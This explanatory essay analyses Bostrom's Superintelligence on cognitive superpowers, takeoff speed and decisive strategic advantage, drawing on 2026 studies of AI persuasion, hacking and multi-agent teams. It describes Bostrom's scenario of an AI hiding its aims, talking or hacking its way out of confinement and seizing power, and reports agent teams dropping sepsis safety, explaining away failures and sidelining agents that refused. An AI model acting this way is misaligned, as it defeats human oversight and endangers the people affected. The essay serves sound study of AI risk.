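# Cognitive superpowers and decisive strategic advantage in Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence

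## Bostrom's argument and the three forms of superintelligence

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is about what might follow if people built machines much more intelligent than themselves. Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, says fairly little about when such machines will arrive. Most of the book concerns how fast they would improve once they exist, what they could do, and whether anyone could control them. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it. Miles Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, judged it by far the best work on its subject to date, though he thought it "hardly settles the issue" of whether one AI project could outrun all the others. Bostrom warns in the preface that many of his points are probably wrong, but he thinks the alternatives in the literature are worse (p. viii).

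His argument about power occupies chapters 3 to 6, and it runs as a chain:

1. Machines come to surpass people in general intelligence, by a wide margin.
2. Their intelligence gives them superpowers, Bostrom's word for abilities at strategically important tasks that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined.
3. One project, or one system, pulls far ahead of its rivals.
4. The leader can then dominate the world, whatever its goals happen to be.

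The conclusion needs all four steps, so a serious doubt about any of them weakens the whole.

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general cognitive domains (p. 52). Takeoff is the transition from human-level machine intelligence to strong superintelligence, a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity (p. 63). A decisive strategic advantage is a set of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination (p. 78). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level. It could be a democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI or a well-enforced set of global norms (p. 83).

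The definitions of superintelligence and takeoff differ. A machine that outperforms every individual scientist, engineer and strategist already counts as superintelligent, yet it may still be no match for eight billion people and their institutions. A chess program does not count, because its skill is narrow.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three of the ways a mind could be better than a human one. A speed superintelligence can do all that a human intellect can do, but faster by something like several orders of magnitude (p. 53). His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a particular brain, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

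The physical world would look nearly frozen to such a mind. At 10,000 times human speed, a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet. Bostrom infers that a fast mind would prefer to work with digital objects, or through nanoscale manipulators, since very small limbs can move faster than large ones. Distance would also matter more, because with a millionfold speedup, a signal sent around the globe would seem to take as long as the same trip by jet takes a person now. Fast minds that needed to talk often would therefore do best to run in the same building (pp. 53–54).

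A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system (p. 54). Firms, academic fields and countries are collective intelligences too, but they fall far below this threshold. A 50% rise in world population would also fall far short of it (p. 55). Bostrom illustrates the idea with MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology and a million times our population (p. 56). If one person in ten billion is a genius of Einstein's calibre, MegaEarth's seven quadrillion people would include 700,000 such geniuses alive at once.

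MegaEarth would probably be well ahead of Earth, but there is no good reason to expect a million times the progress. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on the book, a participant called PhilGoetz pointed out that Europe had under 200 million people in 1700 and still had Newton, while today's far larger supply of trained composers has not brought a thousand Mozarts. By PhilGoetz's own count, which was not online for others to check, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, roughly as fast as the number of scientists grew. Others in the thread attributed the decline to the exhaustion of easy discoveries, since general relativity, for example, can only be invented once. They also doubted that science cut back to its size in the 1700s would keep its present pace, which seems right.

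Bostrom defines quality superintelligence, the hardest form to picture, as a system at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter. It stands at least as far above us as we stand above chimpanzees, dolphins or elephants (pp. 56–57). Our advantage over other animals must lie largely in how the human brain is built, rather than in speed or numbers. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies.

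He supports this with cases of narrow deficits. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise a simple tune but are normal in most other respects, so ordinary musical perception must depend on specialised circuitry as well as general processing power. By the same reasoning, humans may lack some talents entirely because no human brain has the circuits for them. A mind with those circuits might need no more computing power than ours.

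Each form suits a different sort of problem (p. 58). Speed helps most where many steps must happen in order. Collective superintelligence helps where a task splits into parts that people can work on and check separately, or where it needs many skills and points of view. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who thinks and acts ten times as fast finds it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner. Quality matters for problems whose parts all depend on one another, so that nobody can solve or verify them piece by piece. Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time* alone in a cork-lined bedroom, and Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hacks could have produced its equal.

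### Direct and indirect reach

These differences concern what Bostrom calls direct reach, the problems a mind can solve with the abilities it already has. Indirect reach also includes what it could do after building better tools or minds. He holds that the three forms have the same indirect reach, because any of them could in time develop the technology to create the others (p. 58). Present-day humanity has the same indirect reach if it can eventually build some form of superintelligence, though the superintelligences would achieve the same things much sooner.

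This lets Bostrom leave open which form comes first. But he asserts the equivalence more than he argues for it, and it holds only if minds no better in quality than ours can design a qualitatively better one. If they can't, a society of very fast human-like thinkers could work for a subjective million years without designing one. The assumption that they can looks plausible for machine intelligence, where designers can try variations and keep what works without fully understanding why.

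### The advantages of digital minds

Bostrom bases his argument that machines can far surpass people on a comparison of brains with computers (pp. 59–61). Neurons fire at a peak rate of about 200 Hz, while a 2014 microprocessor ran at about 2 GHz, a difference of seven orders of magnitude. Because neurons are so slow, anything the brain does in under a second can use at most about a hundred sequential steps, so the brain must rely on massive parallelism. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second or less, while light travels at 300,000,000 metres per second.

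Slow nerve signals also limit a brain's size. For a signal to cross a brain and return within ten milliseconds, the brain can occupy at most 0.11 cubic metres, a ball about 60 centimetres across. An electronic system with the same time limit could be as big as a dwarf planet. A human skull holds somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, while a computer can fill a warehouse and connect to others. Human working memory holds four or five chunks of information at a time, and a machine's has no comparable limit.

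The software advantages may matter more. Programmers can edit a digital mind and test the result, which is very hard to do with living tissue. They can copy it as often as the hardware allows, and each copy starts with everything the original had learned, unlike a human child, who has to learn from scratch. Copies can also pool their memories. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of one program that synchronise periodically, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. This requires a common format for memories, which the first brain emulations would lack. Copies can also share a goal. And a digital mind could have dedicated modules for engineering or business strategy, as human brains have for vision.

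Most of these figures are hard to dispute, but their implications for intelligence are less certain, since nobody knows how many clock cycles a good idea takes. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, suggested that AI may one day meet a wall of exponentially growing complexity, and that the same wall may explain why whales and elephants, with bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. Bostrom draws a different lesson from elephants, that architecture matters more than size. His reading is at least as good as Bengio's, but if architecture matters that much, the hardware figures alone establish rather little, and the argument depends more on copying and editing.

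### What a speed advantage is worth

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) to the idea that a human-level machine becomes superintelligent once it runs faster on bigger hardware. He wrote that "all that running faster does is to save you time". If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, A can still do anything B can do, but takes ten times as long. He also complained that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity, when nobody knows how processing speed or memory size relates to it.

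Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, answered Davis in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. On treating intelligence as a single quantity, he cited a note in which Bostrom calls this a simplification and says one could use a many-dimensional profile of abilities instead (p. 273). On speed, he replied that saving time is the very ability that worries Bostrom. A small community of AI scientists who thought a million times faster than people would do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour, about 2,700 years in a day and 250,000 years in three months. The millionfold figure comes from another of Bostrom's notes (p. 270), where he argues that such a speedup is physically possible because light, transistors and the thermodynamic limits on computing all surpass neurons by at least that factor.

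Davis's point about waiting is correct, and Bostrom could accept it, since it is close to his own claim that the forms differ in how soon they reach a result. They disagree about whether the wait matters. In a contest it does, because a rival who needs a century to find the answer loses to one who needs an hour.

The better reason for doubt is in a footnote to Bensinger's own reply. He grants that if a discovery first requires a massive particle accelerator, the resources to build it may limit progress more than thinking speed does, and people would then find the AI easier to monitor and regulate. Suppose a research programme lasts ten years, nine of them spent thinking and one spent waiting for cells to grow or machines to be ready. A millionfold speedup in thinking cuts the nine years to about five minutes and leaves the one year unchanged, so the programme finishes in about a tenth of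 the time, which is still a formidable lead over every rival. Bostrom's nanoscale manipulators would shorten the waiting, but somebody has to build them first, at ordinary speed. A fast mind would therefore have its largest lead in mathematics, software and planning, and a much smaller one wherever it must wait for physical processes.

### Whether copies work as one

Bostrom's other premise worth testing is that a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid coordination problems (pp. 60–61). Human organisations waste much of their effort on these problems because their members want different things. Bostrom's claim rested on reasoning alone in 2014, but developers now run teams of agents on a single AI model, so researchers can check how the teams behave.

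*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with a single agent running on the same model, for five models from the AI company Anthropic. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so no program could meet both goals, and the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. The team had eight coders and a project manager, who divided the work into eight parts. The researchers ran each set-up about 30 times per model.

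With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6, so it did not reliably grow with capability. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance gaining views against limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

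The transcripts suggest why the single agent did better. Agents in teams kept to their own module and ran the finished program on real data less often, so they saw fewer of its failures. When they did see one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Across the five models, the single agent's average advantage on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4 when the researchers controlled for testing the program and discovering and fixing its failures. This is good evidence of diffused responsibility on this task, but it does not prove cause, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them. On the recommender task, the same controls explained only 16% of the advantage, and the effect was not statistically significant.

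So nine agents with identical weights can settle on a policy that one of them, working alone, would not have chosen. This counts against readily assuming that copies of the same program will act with one will. It does not refute Bostrom, because his clan shares a definite goal, while these agents had two incompatible goals and no instruction about how to weigh them. He also treats shared memory as a further advantage of digital minds, whereas these agents had separate contexts and could exchange information only through files and messages. No agent pursued a private interest, which is the human failing he had in mind. They failed because each saw and was responsible for only a small part of the job, a problem that identical motives do not solve.

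The tasks were designed so that a lower safety score went with a better business score, so incompetence alone does not explain the teams' results. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had earlier found the same pattern in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Over twelve tasks, ten of them in business consulting, teams on average did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. When some agents in a consulting team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. This is hardly reassuring for an argument about power, since the teams were more effective as well as less restrained.

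The lapse in the sepsis teams was also fairly easy to repair. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help, but Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams did better when the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and one coder had the authority to change any file to meet them. Teams organised this way caught about 32 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than ordinary teams, which brought them back to the level of the single agent.

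## The six abilities Bostrom calls cognitive superpowers

Bostrom does not try to put a number on machine intelligence. IQ scores are informative about people because data link them to results. Someone with an IQ of 130 is more likely than someone with an IQ of 90 to do well at school and in demanding jobs. No such data exist for superhuman machines. If an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, and it might be only a bundle of special-purpose programs for answering test questions (p. 93). Bensinger similarly argued in MIRI's reply to Davis that any overall score for existing software, such as the chess computer Deep Blue or Google Maps, would hide what each is good and bad at.

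Bostrom instead lists six tasks that would matter in a struggle for power (p. 94). The last column of the table below comes from p. 104, where he explains whom a system must outdo for its ability to count as a superpower.

| Ability | Skills | Strategic use | Whom the system must outdo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving minds and on how groups form beliefs | Raising its own intelligence | The rest of civilisation combined |
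| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reaching distant goals, overcoming intelligent opposition | Its strategic rivals |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people, rhetoric, manipulation | Recruiting helpers, talking its way out of confinement, swaying states and organisations | The people it wants to influence |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Taking computing power and money, escaping confinement, hijacking infrastructure | Computer security experts |
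| Technology research | Designing and modelling advanced technologies | Military force, surveillance, space colonisation | The rest of civilisation combined |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that people will pay for | Buying influence, services and hardware | The rest of civilisation combined |

Commercial success alone would not qualify as a superpower. Bostrom notes that a narrow AI could earn its owners several billion dollars a year and still produce about one ten-thousandth as much as the rest of the world economy (p. 277).

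### How one ability could lead to the others

Bostrom thinks an early AI might be good at mathematics and programming but hopeless at politics. He warns against assuming that it would stay that way (p. 92). An AI that excels at intelligence amplification could give itself new modules for whatever it lacked, including empathy and political judgement. One that is good enough at strategizing could gain the missing abilities another way, by arranging for human researchers to choose it as the system they work on improving (p. 95).

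Bensinger leaves open whether a cascade of improvements in programming would also improve the abilities that matter more directly, or whether those would lag far behind. The answer probably depends partly on how quickly a program gets feedback. A program that rewrites its own code can time the new version within seconds, but to find out whether it has become a better diplomat, it has to wait for the outcome of its negotiations.

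Bostrom is unsure whether a system could have only some of the superpowers for long, but he leans against it because each seems to be "AI-complete", meaning as hard to build as human-level general intelligence. He gives two possible exceptions. A very large collective of human-like minds might be enormously productive and still bad at strategy. The teams of agents in the sepsis experiment had a small version of this problem, because the agents looked after their own modules and not the whole. The other possible exception is a specialised engineering AI that invents some overwhelmingly superior technology and can do little else. Even that system, he suspects, would need wider abilities to interpret requests, cope with malfunctions and obtain materials (pp. 93–95).

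In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) uses the term "savant" for a program that far exceeds people in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a protein-folding predictor. He argues that savants must come before superintelligence because a system that excels at everything has to contain them. This doesn't quite follow, since a general system could acquire many skills in the same training run. A savant also only has to beat people at its task, so it doesn't necessarily have a superpower in Bostrom's sense.

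Dominance in a single field might also be hard to keep once people noticed it. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 8* (2014), another guide from the online reading group, one participant imagined an AI that only traded shares and ended up with trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would shut down its stock markets rather than allow this.

### What counts as a superpower

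In Grace's guide, the standard for each of the six abilities is outdoing the rest of civilisation combined. Bostrom's standard varies by ability, as the table shows. For strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, he requires only that the AI's skill be high relative to that of the people it faces (p. 104).

He then concludes that at most one agent can have a particular superpower at any time. This is clearly true of economic productivity, since two agents cannot each produce more than everyone else combined. It is less obvious for social manipulation, because two AIs could both be far better at persuading people than people are at resisting. Bostrom partly concedes this in a note, where he says one might describe two AIs as each having a superpower in relation to the rest of civilisation (p. 279).

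On Grace's reading, the standard is extremely high. An AI that did as much research as the hundred largest laboratories would still not have the technology research superpower. But an AI that met the standard for all six abilities would outproduce and outwit everybody else together. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, it would seem to need only time to turn those abilities into machines, money and allies. It is then true almost by definition that superpowers lead to domination, and the argument mostly has to show that one system would get so far ahead.

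A system can be superintelligent without exceeding the rest of civilisation combined. If five companies had equally capable superintelligences, each system would outperform every human expert, but the rest of civilisation would include the other four systems. Bostrom writes that a full-blown superintelligence would have all six superpowers (p. 93), but this holds only if it has no peers. He accepts this when he says that the speed of takeoff matters mainly because it affects whether one project ends up alone in front (p. 104).

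Bostrom's takeover scenario assumes a system that has no peers and seeks power (pp. 95–97). Researchers first build an AI that can improve itself with their help. The AI then becomes better at AI design than they are, improves very quickly and gains all six superpowers. It prepares in secret, hiding its abilities and aims while it gathers resources and human helpers. Once it is strong enough, it pursues its goals openly, and humanity may not survive. Bostrom offers the details only as illustration, since a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any person could.

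### Power over nature and power over other agents

A patient agent that faces no opposition needs surprisingly little ability to achieve a great deal. Bostrom calls this minimum the wise-singleton sustainability threshold (p. 100). A set of capabilities exceeds the threshold if a patient system that took existential risks seriously, and had no intelligent opponents, could use them to colonise and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe. The system could start without the necessary technology, as long as it survived and kept learning until it could build it.

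Bostrom thinks present-day humanity is well above the threshold, and that people with stone axes and fire may already have passed it 20,000 years ago (pp. 103–104). A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion objected that people at that time were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to us, and that our power comes from knowledge built up over generations. Another replied that Stone Age people had spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. The objection mostly misses Bostrom's point, because he expects a patient civilisation to advance by gradual accumulation. His claim depends on his assumption that natural disasters are rare enough to give such a civilisation time to do so.

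Bostrom thinks humanity lacks unity and wisdom. This is why he separates power over nature from power over other agents. An agent's absolute level of ability hardly matters against nature once it is above the threshold, but its power over other agents depends only on the difference between its abilities and theirs. An AI far more capable than any person could still fail to get its way among equally capable agents. The superpowers are therefore measures of relative strength. Bostrom cares so much about who wins because he thinks the winner could decide how to use enough resources for at least 10^58 human lives in digital form (p. 103).

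### Persuasion

In 2014 Bostrom had to reason about these abilities without measurements. Quite a few measurements now exist, and each can be compared with both the performance of the best human experts and Bostrom's much more demanding standard.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of persuasion, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and they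 could win £1,000.

The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models also moved opinion 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

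AI thus beats the best available experts, at least in text conversations between strangers. The models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, their lead over debaters who had trained against the AI disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect, and accurate claims worked about as well as inaccurate ones. The models therefore won by volume rather than through a deeper understanding of people. This advantage is closer to Bostrom's speed superintelligence than to his quality superintelligence.

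The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

Persuasion was much weaker when people had not agreed to a debate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. Covertly changing public opinion across a whole country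 therefore looks difficult for current systems, because users seldom raise the right subject and cannot be made to follow an argument to the end.

There is a similar gap between persuasion in experiments and persuasion in politics. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants that leading models outperform standard campaign advertisements. Yet Tadepalli points out in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that every campaign and intelligence agency can use this technology, and he finds no evidence of comparable effects outside studies. Successful covert persuasion would be hard to spot, so the absence of evidence counts for less than it would with a new weapon. Still, somebody should have noticed by now if the experimental effects carried over in full.

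None of this comes close to outdoing the rest of civilisation, whose persuaders include friends, employers, newspapers and rival users of the same models. Bostrom's own text sets a lower standard, that the AI's skill be high compared with that of its targets, and whether AI meets it depends on the target. In his scenario, an AI may only have to persuade one gatekeeper to release it, rather than sway an electorate. He cites an informal experiment in which a person playing a confined AI had two hours to persuade a gatekeeper by text and succeeded in three cases out of five (p. 283). Current models persuade best in one long conversation with one person, although a trained guard with a strong reason to refuse is a harder target than a survey participant with an opinion on policy.

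### Hacking

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then build an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the two skills separately for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The research group combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit building, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months.

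The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. In May 2026, just after Anthropic had given selected companies access to Mythos Preview, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent that much on them. In curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries, Mythos Preview found a single minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as good as elite security researchers but said the model had found no new classes of flaw.

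By that account, AI is about as good as the best experts at finding flaws, and much faster. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. This doesn't show that AI has the hacking superpower, even by the standard of beating security experts, because the experts have the models too. Much of the jump in recorded vulnerabilities came from defenders looking for holes in their own software. If only one attacker had had the same model and every defender had still been working by hand, the attacker would have had a much greater advantage.

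The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps. But the institute could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems, the journalist Tom Quinn reported.

### Technology research

Bostrom describes technology research as designing and modelling things like new molecules and machines. Software already meets the lower standard in one part of that field, since Sotos counts protein-folding predictors among the programs that far exceed people at their task. But these predictors do not decide what to build or get it built, so they fall far short of outdoing the rest of civilisation. Bostrom also grants that where modelling cannot replace experiments, even a superintelligence's advantage depends on its access to equipment (p. 277).

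### Strategizing

Strategizing is the hardest of these abilities to test. Bostrom uses the term for pursuing distant goals against opponents who have their own, and the result may take years to appear. The AI Security Institute's simulated attacks measure part of this ability. An AI agent starts on a computer network with an objective and has to find and carry out every step toward it alone. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations, called Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. That takes planning over many steps, but the designers had planted security flaws in a sequence that leads to the goal. A real strategist cannot be sure that a route exists, and has to deal with rivals who change their plans in response.

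Tadepalli thinks persuasion is informative about this kind of ability because it is one of the few tasks without clear right answers where researchers can compare test results with real-world results. If AI's superiority in persuasion experiments has so far had little visible effect on politics, high scores on planning tests would also be weak evidence of strategic skill until someone had checked them against real contests.

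## How a lead could grow into a decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's argument depends on one system getting far ahead of its rivals. In chapter 4 he asks how fast a system could improve once it reaches human level, and in chapter 5 how far apart rival projects would be when that happens. In his terms, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one.

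### The takeoff equation

Bostrom writes the rate of change in a system's intelligence as a fraction (p. 75):

dI/dt = O / R

I is the system's intelligence, O is optimization power (the quality-weighted design effort applied to increasing that intelligence), and R is recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). Doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress, and so does halving the recalcitrance. The effort can come from the project's staff, the rest of the world or the system itself. Crossover is the point after which most of the system's improvement comes from its own work.

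The equation is true by definition, so the argument depends on how O and R change. Bostrom expects O, the effort applied to improving the system, to rise as AI nears human level, because success attracts money and talent. He expects it to rise much faster after crossover, because each improvement makes the system better at improving itself.

In Bostrom's example (pp. 75–77), the outside world supplies a constant effort c, and recalcitrance is inversely proportional to the system's intelligence, so R = 1/I. Intelligence then grows exponentially, at dI/dt = cI, with a doubling time that Bostrom sets at 18 months. Crossover comes when the system contributes as much effort as everyone else, at I = c. From then on the total effort is c + I, so dI/dt = (c + I)I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, the one after that 4.7 and the third 2.7. The system becomes a thousand times more intelligent in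 just under 18 months from crossover, and at 18 months the formula gives infinity. No real system can become infinitely intelligent, so the formula must fail at some point, but Bostrom only needs it to hold for a while.

### Diminishing returns

Much of the explosion in this example comes from the assumption that the system gets easier to improve as it gets smarter. Suppose instead that the system supplies all the effort, so O = I, and that recalcitrance varies as I^p. Then dI/dt = I^(1−p), so growth depends on p. In each row of the table, the system's intelligence starts growing at a rate that would double it in one year if that rate stayed constant.

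| p | Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Growth | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Falls in proportion | Reaches infinity in a finite time | 1 year |
| 0 | Stays constant | Exponential | 7 years |
| 0.5 | Rises as the square root | Accelerating, but slower than exponential | 61 years |
| 1 | Rises in proportion | Linear | 999 years |
| 2 | Rises as the square | Slowing down | About 500,000 years |

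Bostrom's example approaches the first row once the system does nearly all the work of improving itself. A modest change in p turns an intelligence explosion into improvement too slow for anyone alive to notice, and Bostrom doesn't measure p in the book.

Sebastian Benthall, then at the University of California, Berkeley, made rising recalcitrance central to his critique, *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015). He let both effort and recalcitrance rise linearly with intelligence and showed that growth then settles to a constant rate. He also complained that Bostrom gives no units for any of the quantities. The units matter because a system that grows exponentially on one scale grows linearly on the logarithm of that scale. We therefore can't tell from the equation whether there is an explosion until somebody specifies what an extra unit of intelligence can do.

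Bostrom does mention rising recalcitrance, although Benthall claims he never does. The online reading group's guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, lists several areas where Bostrom expects diminishing returns, including nutrition, drugs, computer networks and, eventually, brain emulation. For AI software, Bostrom mostly gives reasons recalcitrance might be low. One missing insight might make everything else work, a machine could read the whole internet quickly, and a project could buy more hardware.

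The guide replied that developers would probably have used up these advantages before reaching human level. A machine that can read very fast would have read most of the internet while it was learning to read. This is a good objection, and companies later built language models this way.

Benthall's other argument is about prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. He models the AI as a Bayesian agent, which gives each hypothesis a starting probability, the prior, and updates it as data come in. Such an agent can predict better in four ways:

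- It can calculate its updates more accurately, but only until they are perfect.
- It can calculate them faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from a better prior, but the prior is whatever it believes before seeing any data, so it has no grounds for choosing a better one.
- It can get better data, but for that it has to deal with the outside world.

Benthall argues that an agent that only rewrites its own code eventually runs out of improvements. This is correct, but Benthall does not estimate how far above human ability the limits are, and an AI could be dangerous long before reaching them. Bostrom's AI can also buy hardware and collect data. Benthall accepts that more hardware and data would help, but replies that they may become steadily harder to get.

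Data have mattered a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models using combinations of public training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of 12, while better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. But some of the gain from data came from better ways of extracting and filtering text, which an AI could do within its data centre. The result therefore supports Benthall's emphasis on data more than his conclusion that self-improvement must stall.

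It is also unclear how near crossover is. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google as an example. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spent 0.5% of their working time searching, the company would save only 0.05% of that time, so the feedback would be negligible. The feedback becomes strong only when a company's product does most of the company's own work.

### How far apart rivals would be

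Bostrom looks at six technology races of the Cold War to see how far behind the second country was (pp. 80–81). The lag was 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for launching a satellite, 1 for launching a person into space, 4 for intercontinental missiles, and 60 for missiles with several independently targeted warheads. He concludes that a lead of a few months to a few years would be normal.

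Whether this is enough depends on the speed of takeoff. In Bostrom's main case (p. 82), a project takes nine months to go from human level to crossover and another three to reach strong superintelligence. A rival follows the same path six months later. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, and the follower reaches crossover in month 15. Any lead of more than three months lets the leader finish before the follower's explosion begins, and five of the six historical lags were longer than that. If the last stage took three years instead of three months, only the lags of 49 and 60 months would be long enough.

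A rival might also copy the leader. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a participant called Larks asked why a government that could see the leader's code would not just run it. Another participant replied that the rival might be slow to accept that its own approach was worse, or might have hardware unsuited to the code. Larks also pointed out that a country leaving a joint nuclear project has to build reactors and find fissile material, while one leaving a joint AI project may only need to steal some thumb drives. The nuclear lags probably overstate how long a lead in software would last, unless the leader's security is very good or the follower lacks the computing power to run what it steals.

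### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, reviewed *Superintelligence* in 2014 and rejected the idea that a small project could overtake the world in weeks. In his view, "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which draws on many specialised modules, and no single trick can improve all the modules at once. A team that builds a better module usually sells access to it, which funds the team's next project and lets everyone else build on the result. A small project would therefore have to out-innovate the entire world across a huge range of modules. If it kept its inventions secret, it would lose the income from selling access. If better software made it faster to write more software, outsiders would also benefit.

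Hanson gave some of his evidence in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He said that most innovation consists of many small improvements. The most cited papers in a field receive a fairly small share of its citations, and the best locomotives have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800. In a passage that Grace quotes, Hanson, who had worked in AI for nine years, said he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices.

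The part about modules has held up poorly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one fairly simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text, rather than building each ability separately. Hanson also told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks far too long. He could still answer that the detail has moved from the program into the data, and Patel and Han's figures would partly support this.

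His point about the spread of innovations is stronger, and it does not depend on modules. Grace adds that before crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the project.

### A ten-thousandfold gain

In a guest contribution to *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He found such a jump conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a team with 100 billion dollars would need to become about 100 times as productive.

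A participant called diegocaleiro thought this requirement was too strict, because a project need not match the whole economy if it can control the part that matters, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. It could also steal wealth faster than the economy creates it.

Christiano replied that even a thousandfold gain would leave the project smaller than the world's militaries. To rely on theft, it would have to be better at stealing than the rest of the world is at stopping it, and he thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize everyone else's. He took the possibility of a sudden change in the value of resources more seriously. If AI research became the main source of wealth almost overnight, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. The change would have to surprise people, because otherwise investors and governments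 would buy in first. This seems to be the best route for a small project, but it is hard to see how a large AI company could still surprise anyone in this way.

A leader might also build its advantage gradually by keeping its discoveries secret while using everything that others publish. It would then know more than any rival without having to innovate faster than the rest of the world. If progress were very fast, a lead of some months might matter as much as a lead of decades did in the 1800s.

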